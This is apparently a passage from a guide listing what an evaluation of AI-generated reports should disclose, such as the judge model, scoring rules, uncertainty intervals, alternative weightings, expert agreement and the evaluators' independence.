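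- **Judge:** the exact model and settings, the number of runs, and the order in which it read the reports.
- **Reference reports:** who or what wrote them, and when.
- **Calculation:** how the scores combine, including any gates, partial credit, penalties or limits.
- **Detailed results:** the score for each dimension, with a separate measure of factual or citation accuracy.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval over tasks for each important difference, and any variation between repeated reports or judgements.
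- **Other weights:** the ranking with equal weights and with at least one other set that a reader might reasonably choose.
- **Expert agreement:** the pairwise rate, the experts' agreement with one another, and the age and source of the reports they read.
- **Independence:** who ran the evaluation, and whether the developer used the tasks, criteria or judge while building the system.
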